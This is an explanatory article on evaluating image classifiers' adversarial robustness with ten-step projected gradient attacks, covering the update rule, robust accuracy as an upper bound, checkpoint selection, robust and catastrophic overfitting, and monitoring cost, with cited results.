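# Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks with Ten-Step Projected Gradient Attacks

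## What is a ten-step projected gradient attack, and what does its result mean?

A ten-step projected gradient attack, usually written PGD-10, tests how well a neural network withstands small changes to its input that are designed to cause errors. The attack alters the input in ten steps, each meant to lower the network's confidence in the right answer. The share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack is its robust accuracy under PGD-10. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

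The attack is weak by the standards of the field, but it takes little enough computation to run repeatedly while a network trains. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), a study of fast robust training, runs PGD-10 on validation images after every epoch (one pass through the training data) to choose which version of the network to keep. It then uses AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of four attacks, for the final results.

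### Small changes that cause errors

An image classifier gives an image a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The image is a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 points with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers loosely call each of these numbers a pixel, since an attack can change each one separately.

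*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary designs specifically to make a machine learning system err. Without a limit on the changes allowed, anyone could "fool" a classifier by swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. The usual limit, ε, caps the change to any single pixel. On CIFAR-10 it is customarily 8/255, or 8 units on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range. A change that small should not alter the image's true class, so a changed prediction is an error. The permitted images form a box around the original, in which each pixel can vary independently within an interval of width 2ε.

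Carlini and colleagues concede that this box poorly matches real threats, since a real adversary might rotate an image or stick something onto the object it shows. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, and that a precise limit makes claims testable.

Random noise inside the box rarely does much harm. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that adversarial images cause errors far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger. PGD finds harmful changes by using the network's gradients, and computing those requires white-box access, which means complete knowledge of the network and its weights. A researcher testing her own model already has this access. Assuming that an attacker has it is the cautious choice for security, because a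 defence that works only while its design is secret fails as soon as the design leaks.

### The quantity that the attack maximises

Call the image x and its correct class y. The network turns x into scores z₁, …, z_K, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

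$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make this loss small. The attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large. With δ for the change to the image, it seeks

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i,$$

with the further condition that x + δ is still a valid image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction of fastest increase. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out as

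$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

Moving along this gradient lowers the correct class's score and raises each wrong class's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable wrong class gets the largest increase.

The tester uses the loss as a proxy for error. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 means that the correct class has a probability below one tenth, so some other class has more and the answer is wrong. A loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the answer is right. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong. If the correct class has probability 0.45 and one rival has 0.50, the network is wrong at a loss of 0.80. If the correct class has 0.40 and the other nine share the rest equally, the network is right at a loss of 0.92. An attack can therefore raise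 the loss while changing a wrong answer back to a right one.

No efficient exact method for the maximisation is known. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that computing the optimal adversarial example is NP-hard. Checking only the corners of the box, where every pixel value is at one end of its interval, would require testing 2³⁰⁷² images, a number with 925 digits. The attack therefore searches for an approximate solution.

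### The update rule

The simplest search takes a single step. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels everywhere in the box, its gradient would be the same at every point, and the best permitted change would move each pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. Real networks bend, though, and a gradient from the middle of the box can be a bad guide to its edge. PGD takes shorter steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

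$$x^{(0)} = \Pi(x + u), \qquad x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right), \quad t = 0, \dots, 9$$

Here u is random noise, α is the step size and Π is the operation that brings the image back among the permitted ones.

For a random start, the attack adds an independently drawn value between −ε and ε to each pixel of the original image. Different starts lead to different sequences of steps, so one run may succeed where another fails.

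The attack then computes the gradient. One forward pass through the network gives the loss, and one backward pass gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel's value increases.

The sign function replaces each gradient value with +1 or −1, according to its sign (or 0 if the value is exactly zero). This is the right choice for a box because, among all steps that move no pixel by more than α, the sign step raises the linear approximation of the loss the most, by α times the sum of the absolute gradient values. That sum runs over thousands of pixels, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large effect. Using the sign also makes the step size simpler to choose, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) mention in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Every pixel moves by α, regardless of how large the network's gradients are.

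Projection returns each pixel to its interval by setting values above xᵢ + ε to xᵢ + ε and values below xᵢ − ε to xᵢ − ε. Clipping does the same for the valid range of pixel values, which excludes values such as −5 and 260. The two operations can be combined into one clamp per pixel, which Kurakin and colleagues write as a single formula.

The word "descent" in the full name, projected gradient descent, comes from optimisation, where the standard task is to minimise a function. The attack increases the loss by descending on its negative.

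### The usual setting, followed through one pixel

For CIFAR-10, the common choice is ε = 8/255 with ten steps of 2/255 from a random start, as in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020). Two rules of thumb give this step size. One is 2.5ε/T for T steps, used in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), and the other is ε/4 regardless of the number of steps.

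For example, a pixel whose original value is 100 on the 0–255 scale has an interval from 92 to 108. In this example, the random start puts it at 97, and the gradient has the signs in the second column.

| Step | Sign of gradient | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | + | 101 | 101 |
| 3 | + | 103 | 103 |
| 4 | − | 101 | 101 |
| 5 | + | 103 | 103 |
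| 6 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 7 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 8 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 9 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 10 | − | 106 | 106 |

The gradient's sign flips at step 4 because the other 3,071 pixels have changed, which alters the gradient. At step 8 the pixel overshoots its interval by one unit, and projection returns it to the edge. Step 9 leaves its value unchanged. Step 10 moves it back inside the interval, so the final change is +6, which is below the limit. A pixel with an original value of 3 would have an interval from −5 to 11, and clipping would shorten it to 0 to 11.

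Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by up to 20/255, and its allowed interval is 16/255 wide. A pixel needs four steps to reach an edge from its clean value and eight to cross the whole interval. The attack can therefore reach either edge from any starting point with at least two steps left, enough to take one step in the wrong direction and reverse it.

With smaller steps this no longer holds, and the attack can become weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests this on tabular cybersecurity data. With the number of steps fixed at ten, the attack grew stronger as the step size rose from 0.005 to 0.10, and it overtook FGSM only at step sizes of 0.05 and above. This is unsurprising, because if the limit is 0.3, for example, ten steps of 0.005 move a value by at most 0.05, while FGSM moves it by the full 0.3 in one step.

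### Origin, and the link to training

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2016 as the "basic iterative method". Their version started at the clean image and moved each pixel by 1 unit per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, a heuristic meant to let the image reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable. For ε = 8, the formula gives ten steps.

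Mądry and colleagues added the random start in 2017 and made the attack half of a larger problem. They wanted weights θ that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the originals. This is called adversarial training. Its justification comes from Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. If the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth, a weight update that lowers the loss at the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues admit, so they rely instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in their experiments. Training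 attacks are short because each step adds to the training time. An attack of N steps typically makes training N times slower, according to Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) in *Fast is better than free*.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8 and tested with twenty. Their larger network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained with 40 steps and tested with up to 100. Rice and colleagues later used ten steps for both training and testing on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues had advised against testing with the same attack used in training, because a network can adapt to that attack and then look more robust than it is.

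### What the label "PGD-10" leaves open

The "ten" in "ten-step" refers only to the number of steps. To repeat or compare a result, a reader also needs to know the loss, the step size, how the starting point is chosen, the number of starts and the rule for counting a success. Croce and Hein call it misleading to judge an attack's strength by its number of steps, and Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish every setting.

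Changing only the attack's loss can shift the measured robust accuracy by several points. A common alternative to cross-entropy is a margin loss, which subtracts the correct class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes and is positive exactly when the network errs. Croce and Hein ran the same momentum variant of PGD with both losses on 43 models, at step size ε/4. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Some of those models had defects that particularly weaken attacks that use cross-entropy, so the difference will often be smaller on a sound model.

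The step size also varies among ten-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 2ε/10 for their ten-step training attack, which is 1.6/255 at the usual limit. Over ten steps, a pixel can therefore move at most 16/255, exactly the width of the box.

In implementations that start at the clean image, a second run repeats the first. With a random start, the tester can run the attack several times and count an image as broken if any run breaks it. The benefit of restarts depends on the model. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 90.4% after twenty runs. On an ImageNet model that Wong and colleagues trained, going from one run to ten lowered accuracy from 43.46% to 43.43%. A CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) had 57.2% accuracy under a single run of 100 steps and 52.9% after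 1,000 restarts, though the second number comes from only 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The number after the hyphen in "PGD-10" is normally the number of steps, as in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026). Labels that include restarts are easy to misread. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use "PGD-50-10" to mean 50 steps and 10 restarts, which takes up to 500 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for a single run of PGD-10.

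Standard practice checks only the last image the attack produces, according to Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*. An image that the network misclassifies after step 6 but classifies correctly after step 10 therefore counts as robust. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that the standard PGD implementations in three common software libraries do not check for success at intermediate steps. Checking takes almost no extra computation, since the forward pass has already produced the scores. The attack could instead keep the image with the highest loss so far, but stopping at the first error is stricter, because the network can classify an image correctly even when its loss is higher than that of a misclassified one.

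For example, Durgule fully describes the attack used in their own evaluation on small pictures of clothing: cross-entropy loss, 20 steps of size ε/4, a uniform random start, clipping to the valid range, and three restarts, keeping the worst result for each image.

### What the percentage means

A model's true robust accuracy, on a given set of test images and at a given limit, is the share of images it classifies correctly under every permitted change, including no change. Its measured robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack. The denominator is the whole test set, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) states explicitly, so images that the model misclassifies before any attack count against it. Mądry and colleagues' figure of 45.8% is a share of all the images, and corresponds to about 52% of those their network classified correctly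 before the attack.

The measured figure can never be lower than the true one on the same images:

1. If the model classifies an image correctly under every permitted change, it does so under the one change that the attack returns, because that change is permitted.
2. So the images that count towards the true figure are a subset of those that count towards the measured figure, and their share cannot be larger.

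The argument works for any attack, however weak, provided that its output respects the limit and the valid pixel range. The guarantee fails if a bug lets pixels break either constraint, or if the figures being compared come from different images. For the same reason, restarts and extra attacks are safe to add if the tester counts an image as robust only when none of them succeeds on it. Each addition can then lower the measured robust accuracy towards the true value but never raise it.

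The two lines do not give the distance between the figures, which can be very large. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed a network trained on FGSM examples alone. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under the FGSM attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Both later figures are valid upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, which must therefore be zero, since it cannot be negative. A low measured accuracy proves that a model is weak, but a high one may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack failed.

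For very small networks, it is possible to compute the true robust accuracy and compare it with the attack's result. Wong and colleagues did this for two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 using mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that becomes too slow for larger values of ε and larger datasets. The network trained on PGD examples scored 97.66% under an attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts, but its true robust accuracy was 96.7%. The network trained on FGSM examples scored 97.53%, with a true robust accuracy of 96.8%. Even this long attack overstated robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1 percentage point and ranked the two networks in the wrong order. The networks differ by only about a dozen images in 10,000, too few to favor either one. But an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the model with the higher measured accuracy can have the lower true accuracy. Choosing a model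 by its measured accuracy assumes that the attack overstates both models' accuracy by about the same amount.

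## How is the short attack used to choose between models?

Most of these choices are between checkpoints, which are copies of one network's weights saved at different moments in training. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Before training, the researcher sets aside some of the training images as a validation set. The network never learns from them.
2. After every epoch, she attacks the validation images with PGD-10 and records the share that the network still classifies correctly.
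3. Whenever that share reaches a new high, she saves the weights in place of the previous copy.
4. When training ends, she keeps the saved copy and discards the final weights.
5. She runs a stronger attack, usually AutoAttack, once on the test set and reports the result.

This is a form of early stopping. Training often runs its full length anyway, but restoring the best checkpoint gives the same network as stopping there.

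Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, apply this procedure to more than twenty methods of fast adversarial training, most of which replace the usual multi-step training attack with a single step. They hold out 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, 1,000 from CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet (which has more classes and larger images). They train every method for 100 epochs with three random seeds. The same selection rule applies to every method, so none benefits from a more generous choice of checkpoint.

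### Robust overfitting

When a network trains on unaltered images, its accuracy on unseen images tends to improve until the end, so the best checkpoint is usually close to the last. Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that this pattern does not hold for adversarial training. They trained a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tracked its robust error, which is 100% minus its robust accuracy, under a ten-step attack. At epochs 100 and 150 they reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates, tenfold. Robust error on the test images fell to a low of 43.2% soon after the first reduction. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, even as robust error on the training images kept falling.

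Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Limit ε | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end | Clean error, best checkpoint | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
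| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, error on clean images fell slightly while robust error rose by 6 to 8 points. A researcher who watched only clean accuracy would have thought the network was still improving. Robust error on the training images would also have been misleading, so researchers need to attack images that the network has not trained on.

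The ImageNet row is less precise than the others. Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released network and attacked it with five steps of 0.9/255. Its robust error also varied widely between epochs, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five. The error therefore clearly rose, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

These results changed how researchers compared training methods. TRADES, a method that trades off clean accuracy against robustness, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many researchers regarded as a substantial advance on plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, its robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint but 50.6% at the end of training, so the published figure depended on stopping early. The best checkpoint of plain adversarial training, with the same architecture and 20-step attack, had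 a robust error of 42.3%. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer training algorithms.

The choice of checkpoint can still decide such comparisons. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. They trained a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 against ten-step attacks. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the customary optimiser, robust accuracy was 45.81% at the best checkpoint and 41.73% at the last. With Muon, a newer optimiser, it was 43.86% and 43.68%. SGD leads by 1.95 points at the best checkpoint, and Muon leads by the same margin at the last. SGD is therefore the better choice here for someone who can monitor robustness during training, and Muon is safer otherwise.

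*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports both the early-stopped and last checkpoints for the same reason. Its training method, BETA, performs about as well as established methods with early stopping, and significantly better at the last checkpoint because it does not suffer from robust overfitting. Its main advantage is therefore that it reduces the need for checkpoint selection.

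The gain from selection also depends on the perturbation limit. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares limits from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds that robust overfitting is more severe at larger limits.

Rice and colleagues also tried to prevent robust overfitting in other ways. At the end of training, robust error was 53.0% with an added penalty on the size of the weights, 48.8% with cutout, which masks part of each training image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images. Early stopping alone gave 46.9%. Adding 500,000 extra images with machine-generated labels did better, with a robust error of 40.2% at the best checkpoint. But late in training, its robust error varied by almost 10 points across epochs and averaged 47.1% over the last epochs, so selecting a checkpoint was still essential to avoid a bad epoch.

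### Validation images and test images

For most of the best-checkpoint figures above, Rice and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the test set itself. A test result is a fair estimate of performance on new images only if the test images played no part in choosing the model. Suppose that 200 checkpoints are all equally robust on images in general. Their scores on any particular test set will still differ a little by chance, and the highest score will overstate its checkpoint's robustness because that checkpoint happens to suit those images. If the researcher chooses the checkpoint on validation images instead, this chance effect inflates only the validation score, and the test result remains fair.

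To see how much this matters, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation and trained a PreActResNet-18. The checkpoint with the best validation result had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. This 0.2-point difference is far smaller than the several points that robust overfitting can add to the error. They inferred that choosing checkpoints on the test set had not distorted results much, but still urged researchers to use validation sets.

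A sample of 1,000 images is enough to choose between checkpoints. At a robust accuracy of about 53%, the standard error of each score is 1.6 points, but every checkpoint is tested on the same images, so an unusually hard sample lowers all the scores together and much of the error cancels out in a comparison. If two checkpoints give different results on 10% of the images, for example, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1 point. That is small enough to detect a decline of 8 points. It is too large to distinguish two checkpoints that differ by half a point, but choosing the worse of those lowers robust accuracy by only half a point.

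The leak can grow when a researcher also uses the test set to choose the learning rate, architecture and training method, since each comparison is another chance to select a lucky result. It can also be hard to tell from a publication which images guided the choice. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, held out 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and, after each epoch, attacked 1,024 of them with 20 steps of PGD to decide when to stop. This is the standard procedure with a longer attack. They then picked the most robust model from each set of trial runs. They write in the text that they used validation accuracy for this, but in the caption of their results table they refer to test accuracy. If the caption is right, the reported accuracies under the attack they used for selection are probably slightly too high.

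### Sudden collapse in single-step training

Robust overfitting is gradual, but in single-step training a network can lose all its robustness within an epoch or two, as the FGSM-trained network in the previous section did. Wong and colleagues named this sudden loss catastrophic overfitting.

They suggest that the training examples are too uniform. An FGSM step from the clean image changes almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network can learn to resist those changes while remaining vulnerable to smaller ones. As evidence, they found that when they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, many of the pixel changes were well below ε in size. On a robust network, the changes tended to be close to ε.

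As a remedy, they ran five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch, and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. They evaluated the resulting networks with a much stronger attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts. The check raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 38.86% when training with FGSM from the clean image, and from 0.00% to 40.38% when training with a random start and an oversized step of 16/255.

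The rescued networks had missed part of their training, however, so their clean accuracy was about 71%, compared with about 85% for the collapsed networks. A random start with a step of 10/255 avoided the collapse and reached 46.06% robust accuracy and 83.81% clean accuracy. Going back to an earlier checkpoint limits the damage from a collapse, but preventing the collapse works better.

Training images are sufficient for this check, although they cannot reveal robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network has adapted to a weak attack, so a stronger attack exposes the problem even on training images. In robust overfitting, the network resists the training attack on images it has trained on but resists it less and less well on new ones. The two can occur separately. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step to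 7/255 to avoid a collapse, robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

The number of images can also be much smaller. Wong and colleagues used batches of 128 images, which give a standard error of 4.4 points at an accuracy of 45%. That is too imprecise for choosing between good checkpoints but precise enough to detect a collapse, which lowers accuracy by about 40 points.

The attack must still have enough steps. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan followed FGSM training through a collapse. Validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, accuracy rose to 86% as the network collapsed, so a researcher who used that attack to choose a checkpoint would have kept the collapsed network.

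Pan also uses the PGD-10 result to decide when to replace the model's weights during training. The program keeps a running average of past weights, which loses robustness more slowly than the current weights. If validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its previous best, the program replaces the current weights with the average and continues training. This needs no extra attacks, because the program already runs PGD-10 to select checkpoints.

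The threshold is based on earlier runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse it fell at least 9.6 points. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

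Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, and none of four did with it. Pan notes, however, that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The monitoring also failed once, when a network kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images after it had lost its robustness on the test set.

Collapse becomes more likely as the perturbation limit grows. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) examines pretrained networks given a shorter round of adversarial training for a new task. When evaluated with PGD-10, single-step training showed no collapse at limits below 12 on the 0–255 scale. Collapses began at 12, but the best single-step checkpoint was still only 3.23 points less robust than the best multi-step one. The difference grew from 16 upwards.

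### Training settings and architectures

The same measurement can guide choices between separate training runs. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that published methods used very inconsistent settings, which made it unclear whether a reported gain came from the method or from its settings. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 from a common starting configuration, usually changing one setting at a time. For each run, they reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10 with steps of 2/255 and five restarts.

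Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, had the largest effect among the settings they highlight. The published methods mostly used one of three values. On a large Wide ResNet, these gave:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% |

Clean accuracy is almost the same in all three rows. Someone who chose by clean accuracy would pick the middle value and lose 4.5 points of PGD-10 accuracy. AutoAttack gives the same order as PGD-10 for the three rows.

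Other settings mattered less, with some exceptions. On a ResNet-18, the Adam optimiser gave a PGD-10 accuracy of 48.87%, compared with 53.58% for SGD with momentum. Quadrupling the batch size to 512 lowered accuracy to 50.69%, but most of the drop disappeared when Pang and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence, added at most 0.8 points. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training made almost no difference. When Pang and colleagues combined several useful settings, the gains were not additive.

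Small differences like these need repeated runs. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the PGD-10 accuracy of standard adversarial training had a standard deviation of 0.18 points across three seeds, so a difference of 7 points is clear from a single run. For one single-step method that is prone to collapse, the standard deviation was 5.09 points, so one run is weak evidence of how well its settings work.

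Researchers can also use a short attack to screen settings before full training. To tune a robust training method that requires a lot of computation, Brooks and colleagues first tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, using 25 epochs of ordinary training and only three of the robust method. They then selected the ten combinations with the highest accuracy on attacked validation images and retrained the models with 200 epochs of the robust method. This screening saves a great deal of computation but could eliminate settings that improve slowly at first and do well later.

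Researchers can compare architectures in the same way. Pang and colleagues trained a range of standard designs and plotted clean accuracy against PGD-10 accuracy. Among designs with similar numbers of weights, the DenseNet family did best on both. DenseNet-121 reached 56.22% under PGD-10, compared with 53.58% for ResNet-18. Architecture search automates this comparison with a program that proposes many designs, scores each one and uses the scores to find better designs. Pang and colleagues cite 2020 work by Guo and colleagues that applied such methods to robust networks. The score must be quick to compute because a search may have to evaluate hundreds of candidates.

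The chosen model can still do badly in the stronger test at the end. One model that Brooks and colleagues selected had 49.26% accuracy under an improved version of PGD but 0.13% under AutoAttack.

### The cost of monitoring

PGD-10 with a single start needs ten gradient passes per image, so attacking 1,000 validation images takes 10,000.

An epoch of ten-step adversarial training on 50,000 images takes 550,000 passes, with ten per image for the attack and one to update the weights. Monitoring with 1,000 images adds 10,000 passes per epoch, or about 2%. Over 200 epochs, this adds 2 million passes, which is less computation than four epochs of training. Monitoring with 10,000 validation images adds about 18%, and with 1,000 images and five restarts it adds about 9%.

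The same monitoring is relatively more expensive when training is cheap. Single-step training needs only two passes per image, or 100,000 per epoch:

| Check after each epoch | Gradient passes | Added to ten-step training | Added to single-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, 128 images | 640 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| PGD-10, 1,000 images | 10,000 | 1.8% | 10% |
| PGD-10, 10,000 images | 100,000 | 18% | 100% |

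Attacking 10,000 images after every epoch would double the computation needed for single-step training and cancel much of its advantage. This favours small validation sets, even though single-step training most needs monitoring because it can collapse. A researcher could instead run the five-step check every epoch and PGD-10 less often, but might miss the best checkpoint.

In architecture search, scoring 1,000 candidates with PGD-10 on 1,000 images each takes 10 million passes, about as many as 18 epochs of ten-step training if the networks are of similar size. Training every candidate for even one such epoch would take 55 times as many passes. AutoAttack needs far more computation per image than PGD-10, so researchers usually run it only on the few models that remain at the end.

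## Why do ten steps already find most of the errors that a longer run finds?

Most of the errors that a long attack finds appear within its first few steps. One reason is that adversarial training makes the loss nearly linear inside the ε-box around each image, so the first gradients already point towards a corner where the loss is high. Another is that many vulnerable images are misclassified before any pixel has moved by the full ε.

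*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tracked an attack with a random start and a tuned step size on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using the CIFAR-10 test set at ε = 8/255.

| Step | Robust accuracy | Drop from previous step | Pixels at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.51% | – | 31.7% |
| 2 | 52.80% | 12.71 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 46.74% | 6.06 | 74.5% |
| 4 | 44.89% | 1.85 | 78.1% |
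| 5 | 43.84% | 1.05 | 83.2% |
| 6 | 43.43% | 0.41 | 85.0% |
| 7 | 43.19% | 0.24 | 86.9% |

If the drops kept shrinking as they did between steps 6 and 7, all later steps together would lower accuracy by only about another 0.3 points.

### A nearly linear loss

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far a real loss departs from the linear one for which FGSM's single step is ideal:

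$$\gamma = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top} \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

The linear approximation of the loss around the clean image x is L(x) + δᵀ∇L(x), and γ is its largest error anywhere in the box. One full sign step reaches a loss within 2γ of the maximum in the box, so one step does well when γ is small. The step goes to the corner where the approximation is highest, and the actual loss there is at most γ below the approximation. At any other point, the approximation is no higher, and the actual loss is at most γ above it.

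Qin and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, and the finished networks had a robust accuracy of 0% under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1, which means a single full step comes within 0.2 of the highest loss in the box, so later steps can raise the loss only a little. The true γ may be larger, because Qin and colleagues searched for the worst prediction error with a 50-step gradient method that could have missed it. They also measured γ on training images.

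Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compared a ResNet-18 before and after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its gradient changes as the image moves. At ε = 4/255, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
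|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

After fine-tuning, a one-step attack left accuracy about 4 points higher than a twenty-step attack did. Before fine-tuning, the gap was almost 38 points. But going from seven steps to twenty lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points in both networks. Low curvature therefore explains why a single step does so well on a robust network, but it is not the only reason a few steps are enough. An undefended network has so many adversarial examples that a short attack soon finds one, even on a curved loss surface.

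In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) measured how much the values inside a ResNet-18 change from one attack step to the next. In an adversarially trained network, the values entering each of 18 layers changed by an average of 4.5% at first and about 0.6% from the fourth measurement onwards. In a normally trained network, the change fell from 22% to about 6%.

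The gradients at these layers settled less completely. Their average change per step fell from 23% to 13% in the robust network and from 61% to 39% in the normal one. The robust network's loss is therefore closer to linear, but not exactly linear. Hou and colleagues reuse a layer's previous output whenever its input has barely changed. In one adversarial training run, this cut the layer computations to about 45% of the usual number, and robust accuracy was 48.78%, compared with 48.75% for the standard procedure.

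### Steps needed per broken image

Doldo and colleagues counted the steps the attack took on each image. They took twelve models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers, and attacked each image for up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4, starting from the clean image and stopping at the first error. The perturbation limit ε was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The last two columns below cover the images that the attack failed to break. A second stopping rule, explained later, often ended the runs on these images early.

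| Dataset | Model | Broken images: median steps | Broken images: mean steps | Unbroken images: median steps | Total steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 3 | 3.61 | 82 | 90.8% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 3 | 3.58 | 79 | 91.0% |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S12 | 3 | 3.88 | 88 | 89.9% |
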